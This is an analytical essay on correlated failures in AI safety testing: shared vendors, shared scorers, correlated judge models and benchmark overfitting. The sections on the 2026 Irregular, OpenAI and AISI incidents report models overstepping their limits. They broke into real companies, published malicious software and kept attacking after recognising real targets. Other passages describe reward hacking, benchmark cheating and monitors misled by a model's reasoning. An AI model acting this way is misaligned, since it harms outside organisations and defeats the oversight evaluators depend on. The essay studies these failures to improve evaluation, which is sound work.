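About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. Using students from two universities didn't help much either, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

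Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covers only one problem and short programs of at most 1,004 lines. It concludes that extra versions may help less than they would if the versions failed independently, so they may still help. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

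This research was not about AI evaluation, so applying it there is an inference. In the analogy, a test stands for a program, a danger for an input, and θ for the share of competent evaluators whose tests would miss that danger. θ probably varies from danger to danger. Almost any evaluator can catch a model that gives out a poison recipe on request, but nearly all would find it hard to catch one that misbehaves only after weeks of work. Evaluators also have more in common than the students did, since they read one another's papers and many of them use Inspect. But unlike the students, they can study one another's results and deliberately fill the gaps.

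### Deliberately different methods

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that teams write using deliberately different methods. An input that is difficult for one method may be easy for another. If α is an input's difficulty under the first method and β its difficulty under the second, the chance that both programs fail is

E[αβ] = E[α]E[β] + Cov(α, β).

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

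Suppose half of a model's dangers show up in short exchanges and half only in long ones. An automated benchmark misses 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Long sessions with human testers miss 50% of the first group and 10% of the second. Each method misses 30% overall. Two separately built benchmarks of the same type together miss (0.1² + 0.5²)/2, or 13%. One benchmark and one set of human sessions together miss 5%, which is better than the 9% they would miss if their misses were independent.

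A less accurate test can be the better addition. Suppose another method misses 70% of the short-exchange dangers and 10% of the long-exchange ones, or 40% overall. Together, it and the first benchmark would miss only 6% of dangers, less than half the rate with a second benchmark of the same type.

Tests that start out different may become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Evaluators who all improve their tests against the same list of known failures could similarly make those tests less diverse.

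### When everyone adopts the more accurate tool

Apollo Research had good reasons to adopt Inspect, and other evaluators may well have them too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sensible choices of this kind can leave everyone worse off, even if the shared tool never suddenly breaks down.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither can see the candidates' true value, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. A firm can produce its own ranking or use a more accurate one from an outside algorithm. The firms' own rankings have independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the combined value of the two people they hire.

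If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire takes the second candidate on the list. If the second firm makes its own ranking instead, that ranking adds new information about the remaining candidates. The theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. The second firm must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since the first firm is then less likely to have taken the best candidate.

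In the proof, the algorithm starts out only as accurate as the firms' own rankings and gradually improves. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well using the algorithm or its own ranking. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does only as well as it would by using its own ranking against a rival that uses the algorithm. By the second condition, this is worse than if neither firm used the algorithm. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but both would still do better if neither used it.

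The losses in the examples are small. In one with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm raises welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

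### Which arguments carry over from hiring to safety tests

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Their paper is mostly about hiring, and only some of its arguments apply to safety tests.

Evaluators who share a test design can all go on missing the same danger, because one evaluator's oversight does not make the next more likely to catch it. Hiring is different, as Hedden and Raghavan argue in reply to the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. The number of jobs is roughly fixed, and after the first firm hires the top candidate, the next has to move down the list, so about as many people find work as would under separate algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reply depends on this feature of hiring. Safety testing is more like their example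 of film awards, where the same actor could win every prize if every jury used the same ranking.

They also argue that separate decision-makers make many of the same mistakes anyway, because they have similar information and biases. This argument applies fully to AI testing, where it supports a high *c* and therefore pooling.

They also reply that a shared algorithm can combine the judgements it replaces. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all used one ordinary shared estimate. Evaluators could likewise merge several tests into one. In the shared-miss model, the merged test would catch everything the separate tests catch if it kept each test's findings. Averaging the results would be a bad rule here, because it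 would dilute a warning from only one test.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining judgements is always practical, because someone still has to produce each one. Safety testing would have the same problem if funders supported the merged test but stopped paying the groups that had supplied its parts.

Competition limits the damage in hiring, because a firm can profit from good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms choosing their ranking methods freely achieve at least half of the best possible welfare. The incentive to look for what others miss is probably weaker in safety testing. A firm keeps most of the value of a good hire, but most of the benefit of finding an overlooked danger goes to the public, and the developer paying for the test may not welcome the finding.

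Their discussion of gaming partly applies to AI safety tests. A single evaluation gives people one obvious target, but when there are many, a job candidate can still concentrate on gaming one firm's. An AI developer can do the same if it is free to choose its tester, but not if it has to pass every test.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it limits exploration. They simulate people who choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, always taking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a good option that fails early by chance may never be tried again. The simulated society identified the better option more often when it was split into groups with separate records, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that this holds in general over long enough periods.

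In hiring, firms have to try lower-ranked candidates because other firms have taken the best ones, though separate algorithms still did better than a shared one in a simulation that allowed for this. Nothing forces evaluators to explore in this way. They can all keep running the kinds of test that found problems last year, so the objection to monoculture is probably stronger for safety testing than for hiring. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little experimentation can do much to fix the problem, and evaluators could reserve part of their budget to test for hazards that look unlikely.

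### How much agreement is too much

To find out whether evaluators depend too heavily on one another, researchers have to check whether the evaluators' mistakes coincide more often than they would by chance. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the answer depends on the definition of chance. They study agreement between AI models answering questions, but the problem is the same for tests.

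A common baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independent answers should be both right or both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 75% of the time and their answers are independent, they should agree (both right or both wrong) on 62.5% of questions. But suppose half of the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 55% of the time. Even if the models answer independently at each level of difficulty, they will agree on 70.5% of the questions. Measured against the first baseline, the extra 8 points would count as a sign of monoculture, although a baseline that includes difficulty would predict them.

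When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to their baseline for expected agreement among 72 language models, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. They prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They therefore advise researchers to choose baselines on theoretical grounds and check whether their conclusions hold under several reasonable ones.

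Whether a study detects correlated errors also depends on which models it compares. Jo and colleagues trained 40 versions of one type of prediction model, the random forest, to estimate whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed these models alone, the agreement looked like noise, because the method treated any question that all of them got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared only after they added other types of model. A study that compared only tests with the same hazard list could likewise mistake the list's omissions for dangers that are hard to detect.

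The baseline matters little to a regulator who wants to know how many dangers get through, because every joint miss counts, whether it comes from a shared component or from a danger that is hard for everyone to find. It matters when the regulator decides what to do about the misses. If the tests share a faulty component, replacing it in some of them should help. If the dangers are hard to find with any existing method, another test from a new supplier will probably miss them too, and evaluators will need a different method.

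## Failures that spread through a shared harness, judge model or testing vendor

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests. All four developers had hired the same Israeli testing vendor, Irregular. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but Irregular's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. This is the best-documented common-cause failure in AI safety testing.

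### The test environment at Irregular

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within 48 to 72 hours. One of its more elaborate scenarios tests whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and didn't notice that a little-known real domain already used it.

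The instructions gave each model the fictional company's name and the simulated target's internal addresses. Almost every run stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain, whose security was weak enough that most leading models could break in easily.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how tests that normally use the internet would run. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. The fault was therefore partly one of communication, because nobody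 checked before the tests began that the vendor's environment matched the one described in the developer's prompt.

### Who found the breaches

Anthropic found these incidents only because of a different one. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began to review old test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents, and on 27 July they notified Irregular and the three organisations affected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

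Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July and says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. The public found out over the following seven weeks.

| Developer | Public disclosure | What its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations, in six runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A website with the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | Another company's service |
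| Google | 18 September | Three companies |

Google's incidents happened in May, and Google confirmed them after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because the companies were not harmed.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed some that belonged in the review. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses,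 flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The six runs in the first review amount to about one in 23,500 of the runs it covered, but many of those may not have involved the faulty environment. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Spot checks would rarely catch such uncommon incidents. At exactly one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Incidents are also hard to spot within a transcript, because the transcripts are full of hacking by design and the models usually strayed only after hundreds of steps.

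### One fault or several

Irregular traces all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular's spokesperson calling Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's account is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because its first three incidents came from three different scenarios.

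Only one of those three involved the fictional company's name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

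The two accounts are consistent if the "issue" is the open connection, but not if it is the company name. Irregular does attribute most of the problems to its internet controls. The difference matters for choosing a fix, because a better check on names would have protected one scenario, while closing the connection would have protected all of them.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the breaches were mainly a supplier-management problem, whereas if four laboratories had independently lost control of their models, the problem would have been what the models can do. That is a fair reading of how the models got online. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend).

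Anthropic revised its conclusion after a longer investigation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, adding evidence that the systems around it were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Its earlier conclusion shows a danger in common-cause explanations, because the vendor's fault explained all the breaches so neatly that it was easy to overlook a second fault in the models.

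### What the shared vendor cost and saved

Suppose any vendor has a 10% chance of leaving a gap like Irregular's. If four developers share a vendor, there is a 10% chance that a gap affects all four. If each has its own, equally careful vendor, the chance that at least one developer is affected rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and the chance that all four are affected falls to one in 10,000. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 in both cases.

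Sharing a vendor is therefore no worse on average for harm that simply adds up, such as break-ins at outside companies. It might be better if the vendor spends some of the extra income on security. Sharing is worse when people count on one test to catch what another missed, because tests from the same vendor tend to fail together. A regulator who saw four developers' results from the same faulty environment would have had no sound results to compare them with.

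The repair was quicker than it would have been with four vendors. Irregular notified OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It disabled the affected test, went through its logs, and says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. If the developers had used separate vendors with separate faults, Anthropic's discovery would have led to a fix only at its own vendor. The other developers would have had to investigate for themselves, as Anthropic publicly encouraged them to do.

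A shared vendor can also notice rare faults more easily. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a developer with 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of having at least one incident in its records, while the pooled records of four such developers have an 86% chance of including one. Irregular could have had this advantage but did not find the fault first. It now plans to have people read more transcripts, check fictional names before every run, and agree each test's set-up with customers in writing.

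The benefit of a single repair also depends on the vendor knowing whose tests used the faulty part. A commentary in SC Media proposes that vendors keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its network settings and the list of permitted targets. Contracts would require a vendor to warn every customer whose runs had used a faulty set-up, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Customers could also ask the vendor to check their past runs. The proposal would not have shortened the seven weeks of public disclosure, since each developer would still have decided when to make its disclosure.

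### Breaches in separate environments

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that did not involve Irregular. OpenAI describes the environment as highly isolated. The models could use the network only to install software packages, through a proxy that OpenAI hosted. They found and combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems, and took the test's solutions from Hugging Face. One of these weaknesses was previously unknown, whereas in Irregular's case the company had left the connection open by mistake.

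Running a test in-house therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure. A developer that avoids a shared vendor can still depend on the same benchmark, software and hosting company as other developers. Anthropic says the models in OpenAI's test were being run on CyberGym, a vulnerability-finding benchmark that Anthropic also uses, and the proxy ran third-party software. Anthropic audited its own CyberGym transcripts because of the breach.

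AISI had a third kind of failure the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them how they were allowed to use it. Digital Trends reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions online across 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, according to OpenAI (2026), and another laboratory's model, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies as Claude Mythos 5, took the rest.

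AISI noticed much sooner than Irregular had. The evaluation began on 25 July, and on 28 July security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Monitoring probably explains the difference more than ownership of the environment does, although AISI's agents may also have been easier to spot.

In one of its actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left exposed on the internet, so tests of two developers' models were accidentally connected. Evaluators who treat such runs as independent could overestimate the second model's ability when it has used the first model's work.

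### A faulty scorer reaches every benchmark that uses it

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to their test. An agent can also get an undeserved score by exploiting how a benchmark checks whether a task is complete. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could score close to 100% on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

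CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, explains the problem in an account of cheating that NIST published. Agent benchmarks usually rely on automatic grading, so the grading code has to capture what the evaluator meant and withstand attempts to game it. An agent that can run code or use the internet has many more ways to pass without doing the task than a model that only answers questions. CAISI notes that other evaluators had already caught models cheating.

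The Berkeley result shows what an agent could do, but not how often ordinary models do it. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rates, which range from under 1% to over 60%, suggest that this varies widely between models. The Berkeley result also does not prove that the benchmarks share faulty code. Like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the benchmarks' designers may have made the same mistake separately, perhaps by assuming that an agent would try to solve the task.

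Failures can also spread more directly, through shared code. A mistake in one of Inspect's ready-made scorers would affect every benchmark that uses it, even if different people wrote the questions. A faulty answer key, like those in the coding benchmarks described in a later section, does less damage because it spoils only its own test.

Let *s* be the share of tasks that a model really solves and *f* the share of its failed attempts that a faulty scorer accepts. The reported score is then

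s + (1 − s)f.

Suppose one model solves 40% of tasks and another solves 60%. If the scorer wrongly accepts half of all failed attempts, the models will score 70% and 80%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 10. If only the weaker model exploits the fault, it will score 70% and the stronger one 60%. Five benchmarks with the same scorer could all rank the two models in the wrong order, and a reader would probably take their agreement as confirmation of the ranking.

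A fault that inflates scores affects safety decisions differently depending on what the test measures. In a test of hacking ability, it would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead the developer to restrict it needlessly. If the score is the share of tasks that an agent completes safely, the fault would hide harmful behaviour.

A single correction to the shared scorer fixes that error in every later run on all five benchmarks, but the old scores stay wrong until evaluators rescore the earlier runs. They can do this from saved transcripts if the agent attempted the task and the scorer misjudged the result. If the agent bypassed the task instead of attempting it, rescoring can remove the false success, but only a new run can show whether the agent is capable of a real one.

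### Judge models that make the same mistakes

Judge models are harder to repair than scoring scripts because evaluators can't trace a judge's errors to a faulty line of code. They can check its scores with another developer's model, but that model may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed about 33% of the time.

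Some of that excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the mistakes and the other two attract 15% each, models that err independently will still choose the same wrong answer on 53.5% of the questions they both miss (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). Jo and colleagues raised this problem with baselines. But Kim and colleagues also found more correlation between models with the same developer or architecture, which tempting options alone would not explain. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. An evaluator who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

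Agreement on wrong answers is a poor measure for judges that give only two verdicts. If the choice is between "harmful" and "harmless", two judges who are both wrong must agree. The useful figure is how often both are wrong. If each judge errs with probability *q* and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q).

Two judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of answers if their errors were independent, and on 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

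Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree most of the time anyway. It is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the agreement they observe, calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, and c_exp is the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ is about 0.28. A value of zero means no more agreement than expected, and one means complete agreement.

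With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that judge models give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that many evaluators share could therefore favour the same models in all their tests. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so better judges may not solve the problem, although they make fewer mistakes in total.

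### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces random error. If *N* judges make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

Independent judges would need to number

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

to make the average equally precise. This is the effective number of judges. A 2026 prediction-market study reports a correlation of 0.679 for ten copies of one model, so the ten count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forecasting is a different task from grading, and judges may well have a higher or lower correlation. The table shows how much depends on it.

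| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number, 3 judges | Effective number, 10 judges | Limit with ever more judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.679 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A panel of judges is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent judges, and a panel of three is already worth 1.5. An evaluator whose judges are this correlated should usually spend money on a different kind of judge before adding more of the same.

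The formula covers only how the errors vary around their average. If every judge scores answers ten points too high, the average score will also be ten points too high, even if their other errors are independent.

A 2026 study of safety classifiers, models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, found that classifiers from several families relied on the same shortcut, which was based on the wording of refusals. Refusal phrases are a reasonable clue that an answer is safe, but a model can apologise, say that it cannot help, and then give the harmful information anyway. A classifier that relies on the wording may label such an answer safe.

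Adding more classifiers with the same weakness would not catch it either, as in the shared-miss model. An evaluator could test for the weakness by adding refusal phrases to answers already known to be harmful and checking whether the verdicts change.

### When an ensemble of judges helps

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, uses an ensemble of judges. Whether this improves on a single judge depends on how accurate each judge is, how much their mistakes overlap, and how the evaluator combines their verdicts.

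A majority vote can be worse than the best judge alone. Suppose one judge is wrong 5% of the time and two others are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 5.6% of the time. If the two weaker judges are versions of the same model and always make the same mistakes, they will outvote the better judge whenever they are wrong, so the majority will be wrong 20% of the time. As with separate tests, acting on any single judge's warning keeps the better judge's warnings from being outvoted, but causes more false alarms.

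Judges also make the same mistakes when they see the same misleading information. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its first three breaches. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning caught two but would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. The cyber classifiers that Anthropic normally ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Anthropic already knew about the breaches when it ran these tests, so the results do not show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar attack.

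Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that evaluators can get some variety without a second model. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs it had received during the attack, without the preceding transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. An evaluator could give one copy of a judge model the whole transcript and another only the agent's actions and their results. The second copy would lack useful context, but the agent's explanation could not mislead it.

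To find out whether a second judge is worth adding, an evaluator needs a sample of answers whose verdicts people have checked. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on an average of about 0.5 answers in a sample of 200. If the evaluator instead finds six such answers, the correlation is about 0.58 and the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. At $20 for each human rating, the sample would cost $4,000. It should include plenty of difficult cases, such as harmful answers that open with a refusal, because a random sample might contain too few of them to expose a shared mistake.

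## Reusing one test set: the theory, and the record of ImageNet and Kaggle

Developers can overfit to a shared benchmark without seeing its answers, by repeatedly scoring their models on the same items and keeping the changes that raise the score. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. Around 2015, theorists showed how severe it could become, but others who looked for it in some of the most heavily used tests of the time found surprisingly little.

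### How scores give away answers

On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a competitor can submit a list of answers, change one of them and submit again. The score rises or falls by 0.01 percentage points, so the competitor learns the right answer to that question.

This trick takes one submission per question. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works on all the questions at once. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that by luck get at least half the answers right, and then answers each question with the majority vote of the kept lists. Each kept list tends to match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

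Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a competition with 12,000 items, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The attacker's final list clearly beat chance on those 4,000 but not on the other 8,000, so the attacker had learned nothing about the task itself.

### Submissions fixed in advance and submissions that follow the scores

If a competitor chooses all *k* submissions before seeing any score, luck is the only problem. On a test of *n* randomly drawn items, the chance that any of the *k* scores is more than ε away from the model's true accuracy is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% gives

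ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)).

With 10,000 items and 100 submissions, ε is 2.0 percentage points, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores are within 2 points of their true values. The margin is 1.4 points for one submission and only 2.5 for 10,000, because it grows like √(log k / n).

A score on *n* test items can take any of *n* + 1 values, and a competitor who reacts to earlier scores could follow each value with a different submission. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that after *k* rounds there are up to about (*n* + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ possible submissions, and the bound has to cover them all. The logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to *k*, so the worst-case error grows like √(*k*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100 submissions and 10,000 items, √(*k*/*n*) is 0.1, so the worst-case error is on the order of 10 percentage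 points.

That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rate leaves out constants. With them included, the bound is about 21 points. The random-guess attack gains much less, about 2.3 points by a normal approximation, but its gain keeps growing with the number of submissions, as the table shows for a test with 10,000 items.

| Submissions | Margin if fixed in advance (points) | Gain from the random-guess attack (points) |
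|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21 |

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Freedman's paradox is a similar problem in statistics. An analyst who picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, and then fits a model to the same data, can find "significant" relationships in pure noise. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses the paradox to explain why ordinary significance tests fail when earlier results guide the analysis.

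*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy that limits what each query reveals about the holdout set, the data kept back for testing. The analyst works freely on the training data but can access the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which checks whether a result from the training data also holds on the holdout set. If it does, the algorithm only confirms the result. If not, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. The method draws on differential privacy, which limits how much any output can depend on a single data item. The number of queries Thresholdout can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that only a limited number of results fail the check.

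Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to public rankings. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. If the margin is 1 point and a competitor's lowest error rate so far is 20%, a submission with 18.7% errors will appear as 19%, while submissions with 19.6% and 45% will both appear as 20%. The competitor learns roughly how large each clear improvement is, but not how far any other submission fell short.

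This withholds most of the information that the random-guess attack needs. On an ordinary leaderboard, about 50 of 100 random lists would help the attacker. Under the Ladder, only about five would set a new record, even if no margin were required, and the attacker would learn almost nothing about the others.

In return, the Ladder guarantees the accuracy only of the best score so far. The guarantee is loose, but it barely weakens as submissions increase. For a test set of 10,000 items, it allows an error of about 15 percentage points after 100 submissions and 17 after 10,000. The Ladder's error in the simulated attack was far smaller. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, but the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that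 competition.

A competitor can weaken the protection by opening several accounts, since each account gets its own scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser would need about ten times as many items if a competitor opened ten accounts.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt

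ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, had no such protection, and researchers competed intensely on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify new algorithms largely by beating the best previous score. By 2019, researchers had been doing this on both collections for almost ten years, commonly tuning their models directly on the test images.

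Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources (for ImageNet, Flickr uploads from a similar period) and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new tests, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

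| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

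The better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one; for CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.7. If reuse had caused the drops, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had had more time to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact.

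They suspected instead that the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had paid online workers to pick out the photos that matched each label, and recorded the share of workers who picked each photo, called its selection frequency. They then built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photos. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version whose selection frequencies most closely matched the original's, 3.2 points lower on a version with more recognisable photos, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most recognisable ones. All three versions contained correctly labelled photos, so the seemingly minor choice of which ones to include changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

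### How the replication made its own test harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had measured selection frequencies with about ten workers per photo, so each figure was partly due to chance. ImageNet's builders had removed confusing photos, but the new Flickr candidates included many. Chance was therefore more likely to have raised the figure for a Flickr photo that 75% of workers picked than for an ImageNet photo with the same figure.

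Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look the same as coins that always land heads until they are tossed another ten times.

They repeated the measurement by showing each photo to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the replacements. In the earlier measurement, the replacements had been slightly ahead, 73% to 71%. Correcting for the bias reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

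The data cannshow how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting and how much from other differences between the photos. Even if it was all overfitting, almost ten years of competition had inflated ImageNet scores by less than four points. The correction also shows that auditing a benchmark with a fresh replication can mislead, because most of the apparent drop in accuracy came from the replication itself.

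### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's design avoids this difficulty. It usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Competitors don't see their private scores until the end. Because the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder, so if many submissions tend to score higher on the public part than on the private part, that suggests overfitting.

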